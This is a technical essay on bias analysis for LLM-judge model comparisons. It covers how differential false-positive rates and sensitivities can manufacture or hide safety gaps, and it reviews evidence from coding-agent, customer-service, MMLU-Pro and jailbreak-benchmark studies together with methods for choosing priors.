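Qian and colleagues report how many of the 445 fracture reports had to be reclassified to reach each of several targets. Reclassifying 14 made the result of a simple significance test non-significant. Reclassifying 20 made the 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio include 1, the value that means no association. It took 35 to make the two groups' percentages equal and 41 to bring the adjusted odds ratio to about 1. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the association far more fragile than one who saw only the last.

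### A bound that needs no anchor

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, avoid choosing an anchor by working with ratios. They argue that analyses with four separate sensitivities and specificities are hard to interpret because many combinations can bring an association to zero, so they replace the four parameters with a single number.

Divide the sensitivity on A by the sensitivity on B, divide the false-positive rate on A by the false-positive rate on B, and let m be the larger of the two results. The judge is then at most m times as likely to flag an output from A as an output from B with the same true status. If the models share a true harm rate π,

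judged rate of A = sensitivity on A × π + false-positive rate on A × (1 − π)

≤ m × [sensitivity on B × π + false-positive rate on B × (1 − π)] = m × judged rate of B.

So m must be at least the ratio of the judged rates, 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5. The judge's errors can explain away the result only if the judge flags A's outputs at least 1.5 times as readily as B's, either among the harmful outputs or among the harmless ones. The proof uses no estimate of the judge's accuracy and no assumption about how common harm is.

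The general theorem also applies when error explains only part of the ratio. If A is truly at least as harmful as B, the ratio of their true harm rates is at least the judged ratio divided by m. With a judged ratio of 1.5, a tester who is confident that the judge flags A's outputs at most 1.2 times as readily as B's could conclude that A's true harm rate is at least 1.25 times B's (1.5 / 1.2).

This bound is safe but often loose. In the running example, with B as the anchor, the false-positive rate on A had to be about 2.0 times the rate on B (4.05 / 2.00). With A as the anchor, the sensitivity on A had to be about 2.0 times the sensitivity on B (0.85 / 0.435). A factor of 1.5 is too small in the first case because 41 of B's 80 flags are on harmful outputs, and equal sensitivity gives A the same 41. A's 40 extra flags must therefore all be false, which raises the number of false flags from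 39 to 79.

A factor of 1.5 would be enough to explain the gap only if it applied to every kind of flag that contributes to the total. This could happen if all the flags were false, with false-positive rates of 6% on A and 4% on B, or if the judge were 1.5 times as likely to flag an output from A as one from B, for both harmful and harmless outputs. The second case is impossible when the sensitivity on B is 0.85, because the sensitivity on A can't exceed 1, which is only 1.18 times as high.

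The exact ratio also depends heavily on the level of the false-positive rates. With a sensitivity of 0.85 on both models, it is about 2.0 if the rate on B is 2% and about 3.1 if the rate on B is 1%, and it grows without limit as the rate on B approaches zero. Over that whole range, the required difference in false-positive rates stays between 2.0 and 2.1 points. False-positive rates of 0.3% and 0.2% have a ratio of 1.5, but they would shift the judged gap by only about 0.1 points. For rare harms, the difference is therefore more informative than the ratio. The ratio is most useful when the tester has no credible anchor.

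VanderWeele and Li apply the same approach to a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru. Women with little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 2.22. But the women reported their social support when they were assessed for depression, so depression may have affected their answers. Because this error is in the exposure, the calculation uses odds ratios and needs additional conditions. Under those conditions, the error could explain the whole association only if depression changed the odds of a given answer by a factor of at least 1.51 among women with the same actual support. A factor of 1.51 / 1.1, or 1.37, could reduce the association to 1.1, and a factor of 1.03 could bring the lower end of the interval to 1. VanderWeele and Li call 1.51 moderately strong but not entirely implausible.

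In the running example, the 95% interval for the ratio of judged rates runs from about 1.14 to 1.98, so the corresponding bound for the interval is 1.14. With B as the anchor, the exact figure is 2.67 / 2.00, or about 1.33.

Differential error can explain away an association more easily than confounding can. VanderWeele and Li compare their bound with the E-value, which measures how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result. An observed risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43, but differential error of 1.1 may be enough to explain it away. For a ratio of 1.5, the E-value is about 2.4. Confounding has to be stronger because it acts through two associations, while a judge's error acts on the verdict directly.

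### Nearly equal error rates

If the judge is only about as accurate on A as on B, its errors need not shrink the gap. Testers sometimes assume they do, and infer that the true gap is probably larger than the judged one, because of a rule that equal error rates bias a gap towards zero. In *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*, Jurek, Greenland and Maldonado (2008) gave examples in which this inference fails when error rates are only approximately equal, even if the rule's other conditions hold. They advise against assuming exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts of the situation.

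In the running example, a small difference between the judge's false-positive rates on the two models is enough to reverse the direction of the bias. If the rate is 2% on both, the judged gap of 2.0 points understates a true gap of 2.4. If the rate on A is 2.36% instead, the judged gap is correct, and above that it overstates the true gap. The difference of 0.36 points amounts to about seven extra false flags among 2,000 outputs.

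A small difference in error rates is enough to reverse the bias because the shrinkage it has to offset is also small. An imperfect judge with equal error rates shrinks the true gap by a fraction (1 − J), which here is 17% of a gap of 2 to 2.4 points. When two models are similarly safe, the true gap is even smaller, and so is the difference in error rates needed to reverse the bias. Li makes the same point about successive versions of software agents. When two versions are close in quality, most of the error in the comparison comes from differential error.

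A typical model comparison gives no reason to assume that the judge's error rates are exactly equal for the two models, even when the same judge scores both. A pilot study that finds no significant difference between the rates doesn't justify that assumption either, unless it was large enough to detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

Correcting both models with B's error rates can enlarge a false gap between them. Li shows that this correction removes the shrinkage but divides the effect of any differential error by J on B. Suppose the false-positive rate on A is really 4.05%, so that the models are equally harmful. The correction then widens the false gap from 2.0 points to 2.4.

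### Objections to working backwards

Lash and colleagues call this method target-adjustment sensitivity analysis. They grant that it is efficient and easy to understand because it requires no best estimates or probability distributions for the error rates. But they raise three objections and conclude that it may be useful only when there is one source of bias and the only question is whether plausible error could explain the difference between the result and a particular target.

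Their most basic objection is that the method does not estimate the effect. It identifies error rates that would make the gap an artefact, but it gives no plausible range for the true gap. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, describing their analysis as a measure of fragility that does not estimate how much under-recording occurred. Errors can seriously distort a result without reaching the tipping point. If the false-positive rate on A were 3.5%, the gap would survive but shrink from 2.4 points to 0.7. Reporting only that the result "withstands" a false-positive rate of up to 4% would leave out this reduction.

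The objection is correct, so a tipping point cannot be the final result when the size of the gap matters. The calculation is still useful as a first step. If the required error is impossible or absurd, as it was for smoking, the tester can set aside judge error as an explanation for the gap without constructing probability distributions. If the required error is small, the claim depends on evidence about the judge that the verdicts do not contain. A difference of two percentage points between false-positive rates is not obviously absurd, and whether real judges differ that much between models is an empirical question. Reporting the whole grid also answers part of the objection, because it shows readers how the gap changes before it reaches zero.

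Lash and colleagues also object that the results are hard to evaluate when there are several biases, because many patterns of bias, plausible and implausible, can explain the same difference. A well-controlled model comparison has fewer biases than most epidemiological studies. But the judge's errors alone involve four parameters, and the combinations already listed show that the difficulty remains even with only one source of bias.

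When harms are rare, explaining away the gap depends mainly on a difference in the judge's false-positive rates. Even if the judge's sensitivity were 0.90 on model A and 0.75 on model B, the false-positive rates would have to differ by at least 1.3 percentage points to eliminate the gap. With equal sensitivities, they would have to differ by 2.0 to 2.1 points. The tester can therefore concentrate on the false-positive rates and treat sensitivity as a secondary adjustment. This approach becomes weaker as harm becomes more common, and it fails if another bias is also large, for example if the prompts poorly represent real use or the expert labels that define harm are unreliable. A single tipping point is then hard to interpret, and the tester needs a method that can handle several uncertain quantities together.

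The remaining objection is that once analysts know which error rates would overturn the result, that knowledge can influence which rates they consider plausible, even if they are honest. A developer who hopes to release model A might find a false-positive rate of 4% quite believable after learning that 4.05% would explain away the gap. A competitor might decide that 3% is the highest rate anyone could reasonably expect.

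To keep the tipping point from influencing which error rates they judge plausible, testers have to write those rates down before they see the judge's totals. For rare harms, the tipping difference in false-positive rates almost equals the judged gap, so anyone who has seen 120 flags for one model and 80 for the other can work it out mentally. Qian and colleagues took a partial precaution by specifying their main adjusted tipping calculation in a dated amendment before running it, although they had already seen the initial results. In a model comparison, that order would offer little protection.

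## How much does judge error differ between models, and do the usual checks detect it?

In the running example, the judged gap of 2 percentage points disappears if the judge's false-positive rate is about 2 points higher on model A than on model B, for instance 4% against 2%. To check whether real judges' false-positive rates differ that much between models, researchers need separate reference labels for each model's outputs. Li and Fiedler both had such labels, but their studies measure task success, not harm, so a false positive is a failed output that the judge accepts as successful. The arithmetic is the same for harm, but a judge of harm may make different mistakes. The evidence on safety judges is more relevant but less complete.

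### Coding agents

Li used public results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real faults in open-source software. The benchmark runs each project's tests to decide whether a proposed fix, or patch, works. Li collected the patches that 35 agents had written for the same 250 tasks. The agents ran on versions of one simple framework and differed mainly in the underlying language model, and between 20.0% and 77.6% of their patches passed the tests. Three judges read the description of each fault and the patch, without seeing the test results, and predicted whether the patch would work. (A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.)

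| Judge | Median false-positive rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median share of working patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

These ranges overstate the difference between a typical pair of agents because they run from the lowest of 35 rates to the highest, and the rates are imprecise for agents with few failed patches. The ranges also partly reflect which tasks each agent failed. To adjust for this, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same task. The adjusted false-positive rate was still 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the less successful half, depending on the judge.

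Li later found the same pattern in eight agents built on another framework, OpenHands, although the 250 tasks were the same. The cause is unclear. To test whether capable agents were persuading the judges with their summaries, Li randomly varied whether the judges saw an agent's closing message. Seeing it did not measurably increase false acceptance.

The tests are also an imperfect measure of whether a patch is correct. Li gave another language model the fix the project's maintainers had adopted and had it review 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted. Its review contradicted the test result for 41 of them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests. These disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, which suggests they do not explain the trend. But no human reviewer had yet checked the patches.

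A developer deciding on a release usually compares neighbouring versions, not the best and worst of 35 agents. Before seeing any verdicts, Li chose 20 such pairs, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons, 32 of which showed statistically detectable differential error. When Li simulated a judge whose errors depended only on the task and the true outcome, about 1% of comparisons met the same criterion.

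On average, differential error added 6.8 points to the newer version's judged advantage. An imperfect judge also shrinks true differences between versions. Because the newer versions were mostly better, this shrinkage took away about 4 points, leaving a net error of 2.8 points. When two versions are equally good, there is no true difference to shrink, so nothing offsets the differential error. For example, moving Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a higher effort setting and a newer framework changed its test-based success rate by −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to 4.4. The change was +8.0 points when judged by GPT-5 mini and +9.6 points when judged by GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals excluded zero.

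The effect on decisions was smaller than these figures suggest. The judge's verdicts and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge's interval showed an improvement that the tests could not establish, and in the other three it missed an improvement that the tests did establish. No judge showed a significant decline where the tests showed a significant improvement. The simulated judge without agent-specific errors disagreed with the tests more often, in about 33% of comparisons, because shrinkage hid real improvements. Li's judges mostly erred in favour of the newer version, which was usually the better one, so their bias often favoured the correct conclusion, but a safety tester cannot count on a judge's bias to favour the safer model.

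Li found less differential error in AgentRewardBench, a collection of attempts by four AI agents to complete tasks on websites. Human experts provided the reference labels. Fifteen automatic evaluators produced 90 comparisons, and ten showed detectable differential error. Eight of the ten involved the weakest agent. False-positive rates could still differ widely. One judge based on GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on the agent.

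### A habit that reversed a result

The most serious error in Li's study came from τ-bench, in which AI customer-service agents handle requests by talking to a user and changing records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%, a gap of about nine points. Three of the four judges ranked the agents correctly but exaggerated the gap. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1, so a developer relying on it would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

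The company policy in the test prohibited agents from sending a message and using a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check didn't cover the rule, but the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. As judge, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It also rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations, but never cited the rule.

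The judge was applying a stricter standard than the reference, and one agent tended to violate it. Li points out that the stricter standard may even be better, depending on what the developer cares about. A harm judge could make the same kind of error. If its instructions forbid any mention of a drug's dose but the experts object only to dangerous doses, a model that routinely gives correct doses would receive false flags that a vaguer model would avoid.

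### Two models of similar ability

Judge error can also differ between models of similar ability. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, chosen because they performed about equally well, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to compare the models. In the table, the gaps are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, and the J columns give Youden's J on each model's outputs.

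| Subject and judge | False-positive rate, Gemma 3 | False-positive rate, Qwen 2.5 | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Judged gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 49.1% | 43.1% | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 23.6% | 24.8% | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 56.5% | 44.7% | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 |
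| Law, Mistral Large | 72.1% | 65.8% | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 37.6% | 36.3% | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 36.3% | 20.4% | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 10.9% | 8.5% | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

In biology, both judges ranked the models in the wrong order, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, as the judges recognised about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers but about 98% of Qwen 2.5's.

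That result does not apply directly to rare harms. About 77% of Gemma 3's biology answers were correct, so with Gemma 4 as the judge, the 23-point difference in sensitivity lowered the judged gap by about 17.5 points, while the 12-point difference in false-positive rate raised it by less than 3. If the same judge were looking for a harm present in only 4% of each model's outputs, its lower sensitivity on Gemma 3 would lower the gap by 0.9 points and its higher false-positive rate would raise it by 11.3, reversing the direction of the bias. For rare harms, Fiedler's false-positive rates are therefore more useful than the sensitivities.

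Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with an interval, before using one set of error rates to correct both. If the interval excludes zero, the error rates probably differ. But as Fiedler acknowledges, an interval that includes zero does not show that they are the same. One reason is that differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate can partly cancel in J, as they did in the engineering results. With Mistral Large as the judge, the difference in J was −0.10 (interval −0.25 to 0.04), even though the false-positive rate was 15.9 points higher on Gemma 3 (interval 7.3 to 24.5) and the measured sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. Both differences raise Gemma 3's judged accuracy, and the judged gap between the models was 9.3 points when the true gap was 1.2. A tester should therefore also compare sensitivity and false-positive rate separately.

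### Judges of harm

Safety judges can make errors at similarly high rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used a combination of language models to judge eight systems' responses to harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, this judge passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe (a sensitivity of 83.6%) and flagged 37.9% of safe ones (its false-positive rate), so J was about 0.46. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to produce more false flags.

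These rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and a larger share of hazardous ones, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses. It flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the second figure gives (0.1865 − 0.379) / 0.457, an impossible true harm rate of −42%. The judge's false-positive rate on jailbreak responses must have been below 19%, less than half the published figure.

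The likely explanation is that the human-labelled responses were harder to judge than the average response in the benchmark. The labelled set contained 859 responses from a different selection of systems, and these were generated from 15 basic requests, compared with 264 in the benchmark. If a judge's false-positive rate can differ this much between two sets of outputs, a tester has little reason to assume that its rates on two different models are within 2 points of each other. Maple and colleagues give error rates for all systems together, so their results do not show how much the rates differed between systems.

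*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judge accuracy across tested models. The researchers attacked four models in five ways and obtained human ratings of 6,642 outputs. They then evaluated four safety judges on a subset in which half the outputs from each combination of model and attack were harmful. When the attack was a direct harmful request, one judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right about 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, slightly worse than chance, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so J was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma.

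A tester should not use these figures directly in a bias analysis because, to save effort, the researchers asked people to rate only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label correctly. The coin flip in the title therefore describes how judges perform on difficult outputs, and the study does not give any judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate over all of a model's outputs. It does show that performance on difficult outputs varies with both the model and the attack.

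It also contains an example of judge error changing a ranking, though of attacks rather than models. An attack called Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, which gives the judge many opportunities to flag something harmless. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest judged success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct. This adjustment removes false flags but does not add back harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the corrected rates are not full estimates of true harm.

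### Is a difference of two points plausible?

Comparing differences in percentage points can make the one needed in the running example look more ordinary than it is. Six of the eight pairs of false-positive rates in Fiedler's study differ by more than 2 points, although only the 15.9-point difference in engineering is clearly more than sampling error. But most of those rates are far above 2%, and higher rates have more room to vary. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles a judge's false flags, whereas a rise from 50% to 52% increases them by only 4%.

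Ratios of rates have the opposite problem, because a rate of 60% cannot double. A fairer comparison uses odds, the number of harmless outputs the judge flags for each one it passes. For judge error to explain the whole gap in the running example, the odds for A must be 2.1 times those for B. In Fiedler's study, the odds ratios for Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5 run from 0.9 to 2.2, and only one of the eight reaches 2.1. For the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench, the ratio between the two extreme agents is 4.4.

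A doubling is therefore more than most of these comparisons between similar models suggest, but well within the range researchers have observed. It is more plausible if A and B differ greatly in ability, or if one of them has a habit that the judge's instructions penalise. This evidence is too weak to either dismiss or confirm judge error as the explanation for the 2-point gap. A tester can turn such evidence into a probability distribution, but first needs to know whether the robustness checks often published with model comparisons have already ruled the problem out.

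### Agreement with human labels

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 language models with jailbreak prompts written for ten countries. In one of several checks on the judge, GPT-5.2, its labels matched human labels on 82.9% of 700 responses.

This average covers many models. If Choi and colleagues spread the sample evenly, each of the ten models they tested in every country had roughly 55 human-labelled responses. The 95% interval for the judge's accuracy on any one of these models would then be about ±10 percentage points. By the judge's labels, attacks succeeded 47.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 43.4% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate were both 3.7 points higher on GPT-5.4 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models would be equally vulnerable.

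More human labels would not solve this problem if the tester used them only to measure agreement with the judge. The example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still produce an artefact, so the tester has to calculate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model.

### Random label flips

Choi and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which they altered some of the judge's labels to see whether their results would survive labelling errors. In the simplest version of such a test, the computer flips every label with the same probability, f, whichever model wrote the output. The judged harm rate then changes as follows:

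new rate = f + (1 − 2f) × old rate.

Judge error that is equal for both models shrinks the expected gap between them. Here it multiplies the gap by (1 − 2f), so the gap keeps its sign as long as f is below 50%. The table applies this to the running example. Its last two columns give the approximate share of simulations in which A still has the higher rate, with 2,000 and 20,000 outputs per model respectively.

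| Labels flipped | Rate for A | Rate for B | Expected gap | A higher, 2,000 outputs | A higher, 20,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 13.2% | 1.6 points | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 1.2 points | 82% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 32.4% | 31.6% | 0.8 points | 70% | 96% |

With enough outputs, the ranking stays the same under almost any amount of judge error, provided the error rates are equal for both models. Even if A remained worse in 96% of simulations with 30% of the labels wrong, a 2-point difference in false-positive rates would still eliminate the gap. The simulations are run with equal error rates, so their results are not evidence that the rates are equal. Many readers would still conclude from the 96% figure that judge error could not matter.

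Random flips also add new errors to the labels without correcting the existing ones. They are useful for testing whether a small gap would disappear under additional random noise, but that is a different problem from the errors already in the labels.

The test can address differential error if it flips labels at different rates for the two models instead of the same rate. For example, changing 40 of B's 1,920 unflagged outputs (2.1%) to flagged and leaving A's labels alone brings both models to 120 flags. The simulations in *XL-SafetyBench* address differential error only if they also altered labels at different rates for different models. Even then, the result would depend on which differences Choi and colleagues allowed, just as a tipping-point grid depends on its range.

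### A second judge

A tester can repeat a comparison with another judge without assuming that the first judge is equally accurate on both models. Choi and colleagues repeated theirs with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B. If a second judge reverses the result, at least one of the two must be wrong about which model is worse, and the tester knows that the ranking depends on the choice of judge. This check would have signaled a problem in Li's customer-service test, where GPT-6 Sol disagreed with the other three judges.

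Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence, because different judges can share the same bias. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges put the wrong model ahead by similar margins. In Li's coding study, all three judges accepted more failures from stronger agents. All three also put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4 by 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed an improvement of 4.0 points that could have been due to chance.

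The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared mistakes too. For some types of harmful request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on outputs that every other judge had mislabelled. Three judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right on only 17% to 30% of these outputs. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

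Combining judges' verdicts therefore helps only when their biases differ. On τ-bench, the judges' errors went in different directions and partly cancelled. When Li required at least three of the four judges to accept an attempt, differential error was no longer detectable, and the error in the retail gap fell to 0.5 points. But when two votes were enough, the combined verdict exaggerated the gap by 8.3 points. On the coding tasks, where the biases were similar, a majority vote of three judges still had detectable differential error in 11 of 20 comparisons. Its average error was 4.3 points, slightly larger than the 3.8-point average for the individual judges.

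A second judge should be likely to make different mistakes from the first. For instance, the tester could give it a different definition of harm or have it check specific facts. Li's judges shared a bias even though they came from different companies.

### Comparison with a fixed reference system

The MLCommons benchmark grades each system by dividing its judged harm rate by that of a fixed reference system. A result between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". Maple and colleagues intend the division to cancel part of the error that the judge makes on every system, but they warn that errors may vary between systems and so may not cancel.

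Dividing one system's harm rate by another's removes a judge error completely only if the error multiplies both rates by the same factor. False flags add to the rates instead, so in the running example A's harm rate was 1.5 times B's before correction and twice B's after it. When the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, its grades make the systems look more alike than they are.

If the judge's error rates differ between models, they can create an apparent difference in safety. Suppose B is the reference system and the judge's false-positive rate is 4.05% on A and 2% on B. The models are then equally harmful, and A's correct score is 1.0, well within "Good". But its judged score is 0.06 / 0.04, or 1.5, which is rated "Fair". Changing the reference system would alter the scores but not remove the extra false flags on A.

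Comparing a model with itself can have the same problem. The MLCommons benchmark also reports how much each system's judged harm rate changes when it is given jailbreaks instead of plain requests. The rate fell for three of the eight systems. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have failed to decode disguised responses. If the judge did fail, its sensitivity was lower under attack, and the comparison made the systems look more robust than they were.

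Another common check is to have the judge periodically relabel a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. If its labels change, the tester knows that the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider has updated the underlying model. But the set contains only old outputs so, as Li points out, the check cannot detect errors the judge makes because of a new model's outputs, however large. Detecting those errors requires reference labels on the new model's outputs.

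## How should priors on differential error be chosen?

The evidence on real judges is too weak to settle whether judge error explains the 2-point gap in the running example, but a tester can still turn it into a prior, or probability distribution, for the judge's error rates. Writing separate distributions for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each of the two models, and drawing from all four independently, usually gives a misleading answer.

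### Why four separate distributions mislead

Because the same judge reads both models' outputs, its error rates for the two models tend to be high or low together. Drawing the two rates independently therefore pairs a high rate for one model with a low rate for the other far too often. Greenland calls independent priors for such rates "grossly unrealistic".

A simulation by Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014), in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, shows how much drawing error rates independently for each group can widen the interval. They simulated 10,000 people among whom an exposure had no association with a disease, so the true odds ratio was 1. They then misclassified the exposure with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in people with and without the disease. To correct the data, they drew sensitivity and specificity from distributions that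 extended only 5 percentage points either side of the correct values. The 95% simulation interval ran from 1.00 to 1.00 when they applied one pair of draws to both groups, and from 0.46 to 2.19 when they drew a separate pair for each group.

With separate distributions, a tester who is less sure about the judge also ends up assuming that it treats the models more differently. If the judge is new and the tester widens all four distributions to be cautious, the draws for A and B lie further apart, although the tester has learned nothing that suggests a larger difference. Lash and colleagues warn that leaving out the correlations can make the adjusted results more misleading than the original confidence interval.

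### A shared level and a difference

A better approach is to describe how often the judge makes a given error on the two models overall, and then how far the models differ. For the false-positive rate,

logit(rate on A) = level + difference / 2

logit(rate on B) = level − difference / 2.

The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. Working on this scale keeps every rate between 0 and 1, and the difference between the two models' logits is the logarithm of their odds ratio. When rates are near 2%, a difference of 0.7 means the judge flags A's harmless outputs about twice as often as B's. The tester gives the level and the difference separate normal priors, usually centring the difference on zero. As Greenland argues, equal error, rather than independence, is the natural reference point when one instrument is used on two groups.

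The tester never has to choose a correlation directly, which is hard to do. If the level has standard deviation s and the difference has standard deviation t, each model's logit has variance s² + t²/4, and the covariance between the two is s² − t²/4. The correlation is therefore

(4s² − t²) / (4s² + t²).

The table uses a level centred on 2%, with s = 0.5. The last column shows the two false-positive rates when the level is exactly 2% and the difference is at the top of its 95% range.

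| Standard deviation of the difference (t) | Correlation between A and B | 95% range for the odds ratio, A to B | Rates on A and B at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 2.0% and 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 2.4% and 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.46 to 2.19 | 2.9% and 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.31 to 3.24 | 3.5% and 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.14 to 7.10 | 5.2% and 0.8% |

Independence, in the bottom row, is a strong assumption about the judge because it implies that a sevenfold difference in odds is quite believable. A correlation of 1 does not guarantee equal error rates, since a tester who was certain that the difference was exactly 0.5 would also have perfectly correlated rates.

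For the running example, t = 0.4 is a reasonable starting value. Fiedler measured eight pairs of false-positive rates on two similar models, and their log odds ratios have a root mean square of about 0.38. Sampling error inflates that figure, but it comes from a single pair of models and from judging correctness, not harm. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.4, each model's false-positive rate has a 95% range of about 0.7% to 5.5%.

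Sensitivity needs its own priors for the level and the difference. Centring the level on 0.85, with standard deviations of 0.4 for both the level and the difference, gives each model a range of about 0.70 to 0.93. Sensitivity and false-positive rate may be correlated. A judge that flags anything suspicious has high values of both, while one that understands the text better has higher sensitivity and fewer false positives. Greenland notes that these two influences need not cancel. But sensitivity has little effect on the gap when harm is rare, so a tester can start by assuming the two rates are uncorrelated and then try other correlations.

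Greenland also describes priors on predictive values, such as the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. Unlike a badly chosen false-positive rate, these can never imply a negative number of harmful outputs, but they depend on how common harm is. In the running example, when the judge is equally accurate on both models, 82 of A's 120 flags are correct (68%), compared with 41 of B's 80 (51%). A tester should therefore use predictive values only when experts have labeled outputs from the same two models.

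### The shape of the distribution

Lash and colleagues compare five shapes and find some fault with each.

| Shape | What the tester specifies | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A minimum and a maximum | Probability drops abruptly to zero at the limits and is constant between them |
| Triangular | A minimum, a maximum and a most likely value | Has corners where a smooth curve would be more natural |
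| Trapezoidal | A minimum, a maximum and a flat range of most likely values | Has corners too |
| Beta | Two shape parameters | Can have two peaks when it is very wide |
| Logit-normal | A centre and a standard deviation on the logit scale | Can have two peaks when it is very wide |

They criticize the uniform distribution most strongly. If a uniform prior on sensitivity starts at 0.6, a value of 0.599 is impossible, yet 0.601 is just as probable as 0.8. They object only mildly to the triangular and trapezoidal distributions, but these also have hard limits, and testers rarely have grounds to be certain that a rate lies within them. The logit-normal distribution avoids hard limits and fits the level-and-difference approach. It has a single peak as long as its standard deviation on the logit scale is below about 1.4, and the values used here are far smaller.

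Lash and colleagues recommend plotting every prior before using it, although differences in the tails can be hard to see on a plot. Normal and logistic distributions look similar, but the logistic puts about three times as much probability on values more than three standard deviations from the centre.

Whether a prior's shape matters depends on how well the prior fits the data. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, reanalysed a study of coffee and pancreatic cancer, allowing for an unmeasured confounder. Replacing uniform priors with normal ones that had the same 95% ranges barely changed the interval for the odds ratio, which was 1.64 to 4.59 with the normal priors.

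The shape of the prior mattered much more in *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* (Pakzad, Nedjat and colleagues, 2023), which compared 932 women with breast cancer in Tehran with 1,000 women without it. After adjusting for age, smoking and other confounders, but not for misreporting, the researchers found an odds ratio of 1.05 for drinking alcohol. To correct for misreported drinking, they pooled nine validation studies and expressed the same pooled results as triangular, beta and logit-logistic priors, each with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. When they let the error rates differ between the groups, the nine corrected odds ratios ranged from 1.93 to 5.67.

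Their priors fitted the data badly, which probably explains much of this variation. Gustafson and McCandless point out that the share of people classified as exposed must lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. Only 2.9% of the women without cancer reported drinking, so the false-positive rate in that group could not be above 2.9%, but the estimate from the pooled studies was 10%. Only about 6% of the draws from the triangular prior for this group fall below 2.9%, and Pakzad and colleagues discarded the draws that gave impossible results. Their estimates therefore came from the far tail of each prior, where the shapes differ most. The priors also differed in spread, so shape was not the only cause.

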